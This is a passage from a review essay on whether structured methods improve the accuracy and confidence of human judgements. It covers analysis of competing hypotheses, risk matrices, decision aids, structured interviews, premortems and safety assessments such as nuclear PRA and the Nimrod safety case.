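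These totals are the closest this experiment comes to a measure of overconfidence. Exactly one of the four statements about the man's tribe is true, so the probabilities should average 25%. They averaged about 39% without ACH and 44% with it, or about 14 and 19 points too high. If the difference is real, ACH raised the probabilities analysts gave without making them better at picking the right tribe. But a person who gives high probabilities to all four tribes may not be confident in any particular answer. Some analysts may also have used the scale to rate plausibility rather than probability. When analysts judged only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100% in both groups.

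ACH did help analysts judge how useful each fact was for identifying the tribe. The ratings of those who used it matched the facts' real usefulness much better than the other group's ratings did (an average correlation of 0.68, against 0.17). But analysts who rated the facts well gave better probabilities only in the group that didn't use ACH. Going through the evidence row by row seems to have taught analysts which facts mattered, but they seem to have lost the benefit when they combined the facts.

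### Vaguer evidence and other tests

Real intelligence reports seldom contain exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six invented cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that rated one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". Participants first gave the probability they attached to each term, so the researchers could work out what the evidence implied under each person's own interpretation of the terms.

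The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment tested the coherence of participants' judgments, not their accuracy. ACH did not improve coherence on any measure. The six cases formed three pairs with the same evidence but the two hypotheses swapped, so a consistent judge would have swapped her probabilities too. Participants' probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Participants using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report they considered no better than a coin toss still had about 30% as much effect on their matrix as one they considered certain.

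Participants gave probabilities but did not rate their confidence separately. If anything, their probabilities were too close to 50%. After the researchers rescaled each pair to add up to 100%, the probabilities were on average 13 points from 50%, while the participants' own readings of the evidence implied a distance of 33 points. ACH did not change this. A procedure that made people like these more confident in the better-supported hypothesis could have been an improvement.

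Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method based on Bayes' theorem, and neither made people more accurate. After using ACH, people gave less coherent probabilities. They also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was more obvious. Counting the same information twice makes a conclusion look better supported than it is, so this is one way an ACH matrix could cause overconfidence.

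Earlier evidence was more favourable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a comparison by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, who found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested ACH on 24 people split across four conditions. They measured confidence, but only to see how much people's confidence in a first hypothesis affected their reading of later evidence. ACH reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience, who had shown less of it to begin with. The groups were too small for either result to be reliable.

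A larger experiment in 2019, which Karvetski and Mandel cite, tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches, with a scenario based on pre-war intelligence about Iraq. ACH did not significantly reduce people's tendency to favour their first view or to be swayed by the order of the evidence. The experiment did not compare confidence with accuracy. In another experiment, 191 law students judged how likely a suspect was to be guilty, a direct measure of confidence in a conclusion. Students trained in ACH gave about the same ratings as the others, before and after they gathered more evidence, but only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

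Researchers have also questioned how common the bias is that ACH is supposed to reduce. In a 2024 study, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets evaluated hypotheses from ready-made matrices. Two-thirds weighed both supporting and inconsistent evidence. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who used inconsistent evidence alone did. That third was about three people, so the figure is very rough.

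The same researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university a similar task in different layouts. People were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses were in rows than in columns, where ACH puts them. Participants in both studies stated probabilities, but the researchers checked only whether these added up to 100%, not whether people were overconfident.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Mandel co-wrote the review and worked on three of the six experiments, so these papers are not fully independent evidence. But other researchers ran the Cabinet Office and law-student experiments, which also found no benefit.

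### A record that others can check

Defenders of ACH can reply that it has other purposes besides accuracy. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial questions because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. A manager who disagrees can point to a particular cell in the matrix instead of arguing about the whole conclusion. Dhami and colleagues accept that making the process more transparent and easier to audit may be a benefit.

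Their own data show a problem with this defence. Only 16 of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a final conclusion that matched their matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose working the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched it. In nine of the 25 ACH cases, a manager auditing the matrix would have read reasoning that did not lead to the stated conclusion, though she could have seen the mismatch and asked about it. Whether readers catch more mistakes when they have a matrix is an open question, because these experiments tested the people who fill it in.

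Defenders can also object that the tasks were artificial. Dhami and colleagues answer that if ACH does not help when the evidence is neat and complete, there is no reason to expect it to help when the evidence is murky. This answer is only partly convincing. The task named all four tribes, so nobody could gain from the first step of ACH, thinking of more possibilities. When the printed list of diagnoses helped medical students, it did so mostly by bringing the right disease to mind. ACH might likewise help analysts who have overlooked an explanation, such as that an informant is lying. The evidence against ACH's scoring rule is much stronger than the evidence against listing hypotheses.

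### Correcting and averaging probabilities

The companion paper on the 50 analysts also tested two ways of improving probabilities after people have stated them. The first was to correct them for coherence, which requires no further work from the analyst. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 30%, 40%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 160%. The correction takes 15 points off each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 100%.

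The second method was to average the corrected figures across analysts. The table below shows the results, with two simple benchmarks calculated from the task details.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error per tribe |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 points |
| Analysts not using ACH | 21 points |
| All analysts, corrected for coherence | 15 points |
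| Benchmark: 25% for every tribe | 13.5 points |
| Benchmark: each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 points |
| Average of all 50 analysts, after correction | 9 points |

The correction cut the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups. This suggests that the ACH group did worse mainly because of how high its probabilities were. The two groups were about equally poor at ranking the tribes.

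The improvement looks less impressive against the benchmarks. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have done slightly better than the typical corrected analyst. One who used the tribes' shares of the population as probabilities would have done almost as well as the average of all 50, although she would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely. Correction mostly stops people from claiming too much and seldom changes which hypothesis they rank first, so it cannot make up for evidence they have misread.

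Averaging the analysts' estimates reduced error more, and most of the reduction came from combining just two or three analysts, which would be practical for a busy agency. Some of that reduction is automatic, because averages of random numbers also move towards 25% for each tribe. But averaging more analysts also improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging more random numbers did not. The analysts therefore had some real knowledge, which their individual errors had hidden. In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, averages were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards, and this difference grew with the size of the group.

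Both methods tend to make probabilities less extreme, which is the wrong direction for people who are already too cautious. Mandel and a colleague examined intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts and found them underconfident. Moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the underconfidence. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science*, recommend statistical adjustments of this kind, along with better training, selection and teams. An agency needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes to know which way to adjust.

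US intelligence agencies have also tried pooling forecasts in a classified prediction market, where analysts could see the group's current estimate. One comparison found the market substantially more accurate than conventional written reports. But the reports mostly used words instead of numbers, so readers had to guess what probabilities the writers meant, and their guesses closely tracked their own opinions. After reading the reports, the readers' own forecasts were marginally more accurate than the market's, so it is unclear how much the market improved on the reports.

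### Asking for a range

People who give a range for an uncertain quantity, such as a cost or a number of missiles, tend to make it too narrow. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews several ways of asking that reduce this overconfidence. People are less overconfident when they give the lowest and highest plausible values separately than when they name a single 80% range. They also do better when they choose a range and then say how sure they are of it than when they must give a range they are 90% sure of. The confidence level requested matters too, since in one study people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide.

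Some expert panels ask people for a range before their best estimate, hoping that thinking about extremes will bring more evidence to mind. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 550 people, after excluding many others who failed attention checks or gave impossible ranges. Participants answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Their best estimates were off by about 22 percentage points when they gave them first and 20 when they gave them last. Only one of the three experiments found a statistically significant effect, so the benefit is small at best.

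Unlike most of the research on ACH, these experiments measured both confidence and accuracy. Whichever order they used, participants were on average about 74% sure that their range contained the answer. When the researchers rescaled every range to represent 80% confidence, the ranges contained the right answer only 62% to 67% of the time, so people were overconfident by 13 to 18 points. Changing the order did not significantly affect this overconfidence. If the procedure had any effect, it made best estimates slightly more accurate without making people surer of their ranges.

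### Training in probability

Training can teach the rules of probability directly. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the alternative they had judged more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, using tree diagrams that divide a population into numbers of people, 83% did. This is a large gain in coherence on textbook problems, but it is weak evidence that the training improves forecasts of real events.

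Forecasting tournaments can test whether structured methods make forecasters more accurate, because every question eventually has an answer. After its failure over Iraq, the US intelligence community set up a research agency, IARPA, which sponsored a four-year series of tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes how five university-based teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probability forecasts. One team, the Good Judgment Project, tested a short course in probability on its forecasters.

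Moore and colleagues found that this hour of training helped mostly by lowering confidence. Forecasters who call too many things certain can improve their scores by saying 100% less often, even if they learn nothing new about world politics.

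## Do managers judge better with planning models, scoring schemes and structured interviews?

A manager who uses software to plan a factory's production has little chance to find out whether it helped, because she learns what her plan cost but not what a different plan would have cost. A forecaster in a tournament, by contrast, eventually learns whether each prediction came true. Researchers can find out whether planning software helps by giving people planning problems with and without it.

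### A planning model that people believed in

*User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (Davis and Kottemann, 1994) reports two such experiments on a what-if model, a program that calculates the projected cost of any plan a user enters. The user can try several plans before choosing one.

In the first experiment, 45 people planned production both with and without the model. Their costs averaged about $2.7 million with it and $2.9 million without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Twenty-six of them had lower costs with the model, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce 26 or more about one time in five. Yet 39 believed that the model had helped them.

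Those counts suggest overconfidence but don't establish it. Someone who thought it only slightly more likely than not that the model had helped would still answer yes, so all 45 could answer yes without being overconfident. Stronger evidence is that 14 of the 19 people who had done worse with the model still rated it as helpful after seeing their results.

Costs varied so widely that a single result, good or bad, is weak evidence about the model. One can defend the 14 on that basis, but it also means that most people should have been unsure. With so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a saving of 5% or 10%, which would be valuable to any factory.

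In the second experiment, costs averaged $6.6 million. A simple formula for setting production would have cut the average to $0.5 million, though costs again varied greatly, so a few disastrous plans may account for much of the difference. Participants who had not seen the formula's results rated it no better than the what-if model. They had little way of knowing how good the formula was, but they had apparently not learned from working on the problem how much better they could do.

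Davis and Kottemann asked people what they thought of the model, not how sure they were of any particular plan. Their results therefore have little bearing on a reviewer's confidence in a single verdict, and more on her employer's belief that using a certain tool improves decisions. Davis and Kottemann attribute this belief to an illusion of control, in which people feel they controlled an outcome when they were only busy working on it.

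### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Many managers score their risks instead of modelling them. One scoring scheme is the risk matrix, a grid with categories of probability along one side and categories of harm along the other. The manager places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score shows how urgently to deal with it. Oil companies, health services and governments use these grids, and international standards recommend them.

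Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, work through an example from oil drilling in which losing drilling fluid in one section of a well could lead to three kinds of trouble. Each side of the matrix has six categories, scored from 1 to 6, and the risk score is the product of the two category scores. The last column below shows the expected loss, or the probability multiplied by the cost. It uses the middle of each cost range and, for a blowout, the $50 million that Thomas and colleagues assume.

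| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Scores | Risk score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 | 20 | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 | 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 | 12 | $2.5 million |

The scores put the three risks in exactly the wrong order. Severe fluid losses land in a red cell, meaning the company must act, while the other two land in yellow cells. Yet a blowout has the largest expected loss if it would cost more than $25 million, and BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico were on the scale of $50 billion. This matrix gives a loss of that size the same score as a loss of $21 million.

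The ranking reverses because the scores shrink large differences in cost more than large differences in probability, which puts frequent, cheap accidents above rare, ruinous ones. Fluid losses are eight times as likely as a blowout, and their probability score is 2.5 times as high. A blowout costs about 17 times as much as the fluid losses, but its cost score is only 1.5 times as high.

The order also depends on choices that have nothing to do with drilling. Some companies number their categories the other way, so that 1 is the worst. Thomas and colleagues show that the blowout then comes first, fluid losses second and loss of well control last. The category boundaries also change the order. If the company keeps the cost scores but redraws the probability categories, starting at 1% and making each upper limit twice the one below, loss of well control comes first with 25 points and the other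 two tie at 24. If each limit is two and a half times the one below, fluid losses lead again, with 24 points against 20 and 18.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, attributes much of this to doing arithmetic on rankings. A score of 4 means only that a risk ranks above one scored 3, so multiplying two such scores has no defined meaning. Krisper also repeats an example in which a US military standard gives a lower rating to a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour than to a leak of ten pounds once a week, because both count as frequent and each ounce counts as negligible. The small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

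Krisper finds ambiguous category wording in ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard. Engineers using the standard rate how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. One category covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation met six times a year could arguably go in either. In a borderline case, the choice can lower the standard's requirements for a product from level D to level C, which Krisper says halves the development work. A manager who reads only the final level cannot tell whether the engineers thought the case was clear or disagreed about it.

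### Can a matrix be worse than guessing?

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, started much of this criticism and called the ratings "worse than useless" for some kinds of risk. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the argument using a matrix with only two categories on each side, low and high. A hazard that is high on both sides is a high risk, one that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one is a medium risk.

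Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. Suppose too that more severe hazards are rarer, with each hazard's frequency and severity adding up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium on the matrix, and its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. A manager who used the matrix to choose the larger risk from such a pair would be wrong every time, which is worse than the half they would get right by tossing a coin.

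The example is artificial, but its main assumption is realistic. Severe hazards tend to be rare because organisations work hardest to prevent the accidents that would do the most harm.

Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), so the argument applied to them, but every infection that the matrix rated medium still had a larger calculated risk than every infection it rated low. The researchers found reversals only when they invented hazards that followed the same general pattern as the real ones. Two of these were rated medium although their calculated risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were well below the 3 calculated for a real virus rated low.

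This matrix probably did better than the drilling one because nearly all its frequency categories grew tenfold at each step, and so did the severity values behind the other axis. A step along either axis therefore changes the risk by about the same factor. The matrix was still crude, since its low category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The "true" risks also depended on severity values that the researchers had assigned by judgement, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV, so the test compared the matrix with a rough calculation rather than with actual harm. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning matrices altogether, but would use them only to inform decisions, not to determine them.

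Risk matrices may create an appearance of agreement, although supporters often praise them for helping people communicate. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 30 petroleum engineering papers that recommended matrices as best practice. One paper defined a "frequent" event as happening more than once a year, and another as happening more than once in ten years. Written definitions may not solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were given guidelines that defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but still took it to mean anything from 43% to 99%. Two managers can therefore both sign off a risk as "very likely" while holding quite different beliefs about it.

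None of this work measured confidence. The critics show that a matrix can get priorities wrong, mostly by arithmetic rather than by comparing the decisions of people who have a matrix with those of people who don't. A coloured grid may plausibly also make managers too sure of their priorities, but the critics don't show that it does. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that they do, though they allow that a matrix may be better than nothing if it gets people talking about their risks.

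### Stars and dogs

An experiment on a different matrix, the Boston Consulting Group's portfolio matrix (BCG matrix), did compare decisions. This matrix sorts a company's businesses by market share and market growth, not by profit. Businesses high on both are "stars", which deserve investment, and those low on both are "dogs", which the company should consider selling.

Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of Portfolio Planning Methods on Decision Making*, asked 1,015 people to act as managers and choose between an investment that would double their money and one that would lose half of it. Six administrators ran the experiment 27 times in six countries over five years. Telling people about the BCG matrix made them more likely to choose the losing investment. Of those told about the matrix, 64% chose the losing investment, as did 87% of those who used the matrix in their analysis.

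The 87% figure overstates the matrix's effect, because people chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been less inclined to look at profits anyway. The comparison between people who were told about the matrix and people who were not is better evidence. It shows that a well-known framework can lead people to overlook an obvious fact. It does not show how often this happens in companies, where the business with the large share of a growing market may well be the profitable one. Armstrong and Brodie (2004), in *Portfolio Planning Methods*, agreed with a critic that their study was flawed and that managers probably misuse such methods.

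The BCG matrix did harm by drawing attention away from the information that mattered, whereas the drilling matrix distorted that information. An incomplete list of diagnoses may have diverted the attention of the medical students in Berlin in much the same way. That list also made the students more confident, but it is unknown whether the BCG matrix had this effect, because Armstrong and Brodie's published results cover only what people chose.

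### Formulas that people don't trust

Krisper would replace matrices with calculation, as would Thomas and colleagues. Statistical formulas can improve on expert judgement, but only if people use them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of the two and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, studied why people don't use decision aids. They asked 114 American students to imagine they were lawyers assessing potential jurors. Each juror was a real person who had answered a national survey. The students saw five facts about each juror, such as age and how often the person attended religious services. They then judged whether the person thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life, and estimated how likely that judgment was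 to be right, from 50% to 100%.

About half the students could also click a button to see a statistical formula's answer and the probability that it was right. The researchers told them that the formula had been right for 77% of the people used to build it and might do slightly worse on new people. The table shows results for the final 60 jurors and the formula's accuracy, which the researchers measured on new cases.

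| | Share right | Mean confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without the formula | 61–62% | 75–76% | 0.26 |
| Students who could consult it | 65% | 76–77% | 0.23 |
| The formula alone | 74% | about 75% | 0.20 |

Access to the formula made the students more accurate but did not change their confidence. This is evidence against the idea that procedures mainly raise confidence. Overconfidence fell by two or three points, but the change was not statistically significant. Without the formula, the students' Brier scores were slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

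The students could have gained much more by copying the formula's answers and probabilities. They would have been right about 74% of the time and about 75% confident, with almost no overconfidence. But they looked at the formula for only 30% to 43% of the jurors, and when they disagreed with it, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Afterwards, one group estimated on average that they had been right in 49% of those cases, and the other group estimated 61%.

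Sieck and Arkes suspected that overconfidence was keeping people from using the formula, but they had trouble reducing that overconfidence. Telling students the right answer after each of 120 practice cases did not help, and neither did showing people a graph of their own confidence and accuracy in a second experiment. In the third, students had to study such a graph and then enter the figures from memory, including how far they should adjust their confidence. They then consulted the formula for 68% of the jurors, against 48% in a control group. They were right 68% of the time instead of 64%, and no more confident, so their overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6.

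Professionals neglect formulas too. Sieck and Arkes describe a simple rule that helped emergency doctors tell which patients had a dangerous heart condition. It worked very well while the researchers required the doctors to use it, but once its use was voluntary, they applied it to only 2.8% of patients. In another study, 96% of American emergency physicians knew of a rule for deciding whether an ankle might be broken, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. Only two of 91 auditors consistently used a formula for rating bonds.

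Overconfidence may not be the main reason. A formula takes time to use, may seem to threaten a professional's standing, and leaves out things a doctor can see about a patient. In the juror experiments, students who disliked statistics also tended to consult the formula less. But the third experiment is fairly good evidence that overconfidence contributes, because the students did the graph exercise before they had heard of the formula.

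Popularity is therefore a poor guide to which procedures work. A what-if model gives the manager plenty to do and leaves the decision to her, whereas a formula makes the decision for her. Nearly everyone in Davis and Kottemann's first experiment thought the what-if model helped. If organisations keep the procedures that their staff find helpful, they may keep more of those that leave the decision to managers than the evidence warrants.

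### Structured and unstructured interviews

Employers can structure a judgement without replacing it with a formula. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a written scale, whereas in an unstructured one she asks whatever she likes and forms an impression.

Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. In a 2022 re-examination of the research, Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation with later performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. By a rough conversion, an employer who took the higher-scoring of two candidates would get the better worker about 64% of the time after structured interviews and 56% of the time after unstructured ones, compared with 50% by chance. These figures measure only accuracy, so they do not show how much, if at all, structure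 raises interviewers' confidence in their choices.

The success of interview scoring complicates Krisper's objection to arithmetic on rankings. An interviewer's ratings of 4 out of 5 for teamwork and 3 for planning are also just rankings, and adding them is no more legitimate in theory, yet the totals predict performance. Researchers should therefore judge a scoring scheme by comparing its scores with outcomes, as they have done for interviews over many decades. This comparison is much harder for risk matrices, because blowouts are rare and companies try to prevent the ones they foresee.

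People keep trusting unstructured interviews despite their poor record. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades. The predictors always had useful background information, including earlier grades. They also interviewed some of the students whose grades they were predicting, and could ask them whatever they wanted.

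The interviews made the predictions worse. The interviewers already had a good predictor, the earlier grades, but they also relied on impressions from a conversation that told them little. Some interviewees were secretly choosing their answers by a random rule, so their answers carried no information. The interviewers were just as confident in their impressions of these interviewees as of those who answered honestly. In a later study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

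People trusted a method that made them less accurate, which is what critics fear from checklists and matrices, but this method had hardly any structure. So it is unfair to compare a procedure's users with an ideal judge. If a company drops a rubric because it breeds false confidence, its managers will go back to conversations and hunches, which can also breed false confidence.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

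The premortem is a procedure meant to make people less sure of their plans. Before a project begins, its team imagines that it has failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it partly because people who doubt a plan are often reluctant to say so once their colleagues have agreed on it.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* and found that it lowered people's confidence in a plan. So structured procedures do not always raise confidence, and the effect depends on what people do in them. But the experiment did not measure accuracy, while the interview research lacks measures of confidence. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, as they often are about plans. Klein also invented the technique, which is a reason to want tests by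 other researchers.

Similar exercises have had uneven results. Listing the evidence against their own diagnoses did not make the Brazilian medical students less confident. Sieck and Arkes recount that in a 1980 experiment, people became less overconfident when they wrote down reasons for and against each possible answer to general-knowledge questions. A later study of forecasts did not find this benefit, and other, unpublished attempts to reproduce it have also failed. The premortem may work better because participants are told to assume failure, so they have to explain it instead of deciding whether it is likely.

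## Do safety analyses, audits and safety cases make engineers' beliefs about safety more accurate?

Engineers who estimate the risk of a major accident seldom find out whether they were right. Suppose a team calculates that a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year, and the plant then runs for 40 years without exploding. That record would be 99.6% likely if the estimate were correct, but still 96% likely if the true risk were ten times higher. Researchers studying whether safety procedures make engineers' beliefs more accurate therefore have few correct answers to compare those beliefs with, and they rely heavily on investigators' reports written after something has gone wrong.

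Engineers' beliefs about safety can go wrong through probative blindness, the unwarranted assurance that Rae and Alexander described. A clean audit warrants less assurance the more often such audits pass defective plants. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a plant has no serious defect, and it then passes an audit. If such audits pass 95% of sound plants and 30% of defective ones, she should now be about 93% sure. If they pass 90% of defective ones, she should be only about 81% sure. The audit report may look the same in both cases, so she may well end up equally confident in both.

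This can happen even when everyone is honest and diligent. Auditors can check every document thoroughly without examining the part that is about to fail. The audit then produces no warning, so the problem is different from ignoring one. Rae and Alexander think this problem helps explain why organisations don't change their beliefs about danger as conditions get worse, a central theme in theories of how disasters develop.

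### Expert estimates of rare accidents

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed evidence from several fields on whether experts, panels and formal methods improve estimates of accident risk as much as they increase people's trust in those estimates. They found mixed results.

Experts plausibly have an advantage when they understand what causes an outcome. For example, an engineer can calculate whether a loaded structure will stand or how a fire will spread. Rae and Alexander think this advantage is strongest where a few physical laws determine the result, and weakest where it is unclear what the calculation should include. Many major accidents are closer to the second case, because they depend on how people and organisations behave as well as on physics.

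Experience seems to improve risk estimates less than one might expect. In one study, insurance underwriters judged mortality risks of the kind they dealt with at work and did only slightly better than lay people. According to Rae and Alexander, experts do no better than lay people when nobody knows the outcome until after the estimate. Experts also give narrower ranges without being more accurate, so they are more overconfident. But the evidence on accuracy is thin, as none of eight other studies comparing expert and lay judgements of risk measured which group was closer to the truth.

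Practice improves judgement only when people get feedback, and some safety targets are too strict for engineers to get any. At the least demanding level of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-critical electronics, equipment in continuous use may fail dangerously up to once per 100,000 hours. An engineer would have to run a device for about 34 years without such a failure to be 95% sure that it met this limit. She could instead run 34 identical devices for a year, but at the most demanding level she would need 34,000. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts who give probabilities for such systems are in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it, not estimating the remaining risk.

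Panels do better than individuals because averaging lets overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Suppose a plant will have 10 leaks next year and two engineers predict 6 and 18. Their errors are 4 and 8, or 6 on average, but their average prediction is 12, which is off by only 2. If they predict 14 and 18 instead, both too high, their average prediction is 16, which is off by 6, the same as their average error. Averaging therefore helps when the truth lies between the estimates, and otherwise does no worse than picking an engineer at random.

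Averaging experts' estimates works less well when some experts are wildly wrong. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert estimates with true values that became known later, and found a few enormous errors. One such error can pull a simple average far from the truth, even in a large panel. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Critics object that good scores may reflect skill at stating probabilities more than knowledge of the subject. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration. After 25 years, the two sides still disagreed about how well the method works.

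There is much less evidence for more complicated ways of combining opinions. In research on accidents at sea, one review found more than 30 papers that fed expert opinions into Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how some events change the probability of others. Most of the papers claimed greater objectivity and less bias, but none showed greater accuracy. In another popular method, experts compare factors in pairs, and their answers are turned into weights. One paper on it reported that managers would "feel more confident", again without evidence of better estimates. Rae and Alexander conclude that such methods increase "apparent validity" without increasing actual validity. The methods may still improve accuracy, but without evidence that they do, managers have no reason to feel more confident.

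In the highlights that accompany their article, Rae and Alexander state that methods of combining expert risk estimates do not improve validity. That contradicts their finding that simple averaging nearly always helps, so a reader who saw only the highlights would be too pessimistic about expert panels.

### Predictions and the accident record

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test some estimates of its risk. According to the trade publication SHP, engineers put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 before the Challenger launch of 1986, while NASA's leaders put it at around 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the leaders had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million.

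The leaders were clearly overconfident, but the figures don't show that a structured procedure made them so. The combined estimate also depends heavily on how one averages the opinions. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, while averaging on a logarithmic scale, which some analysts prefer for very small probabilities, gives about 1 in 3,200.

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to make such estimates more reliable. They list the ways a plant could fail, break each one into component failures and human errors, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether breaking up a problem this way makes forecasts more accurate. Errors in the individual estimates may cancel out, but the analysts' model of how the plant fails may be wrong.

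The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's nuclear power plants have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States, so the estimate implies about one core melt worldwide. The table compares the estimate with several ways of counting the severe accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the events as independent.

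| What one counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many if the 1975 estimate were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents worldwide, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| Reactors that melted, worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

Every count gives a rate two to five times the estimate, but most of these differences could be due to chance. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent events, and the count of reactors is weaker evidence against the estimate than it looks. The meltdowns do show a weakness in assessing reactors one at a time, since a single flood can disable several.

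There are reasonable arguments for each count. One reason to exclude Chernobyl is that the 1975 study examined two American plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different physics and no comparable containment building. But a country that wants to know the risk of nuclear power as people actually run it has no reason to ignore Chernobyl. Adding the partial melts in early and experimental reactors would make the record look worse, while leaving out older designs would make it look better but leave fewer years of operation to judge by. Anyone choosing among these counts already knows where the accidents happened, so they can easily pick one that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

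The accident record is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too low, but there is better evidence that the analysts were too sure of it. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the commission that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, though the group could not say whether they were too high or too low. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

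### The Nimrod safety case

People who write a safety case have to commit themselves to the conclusion that a system is safe enough. On 2 September 2006, a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Escaped fuel had reached an exposed part of a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report.

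The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. They were supposed to identify the serious hazards and show that each was under control. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the duct was among them. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job properly.

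Haddon-Cave found that the project team and QinetiQ, who should have challenged the company's work, had supported signing off its reports without checking them adequately. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the risk of a fire from the duct as "tolerable".

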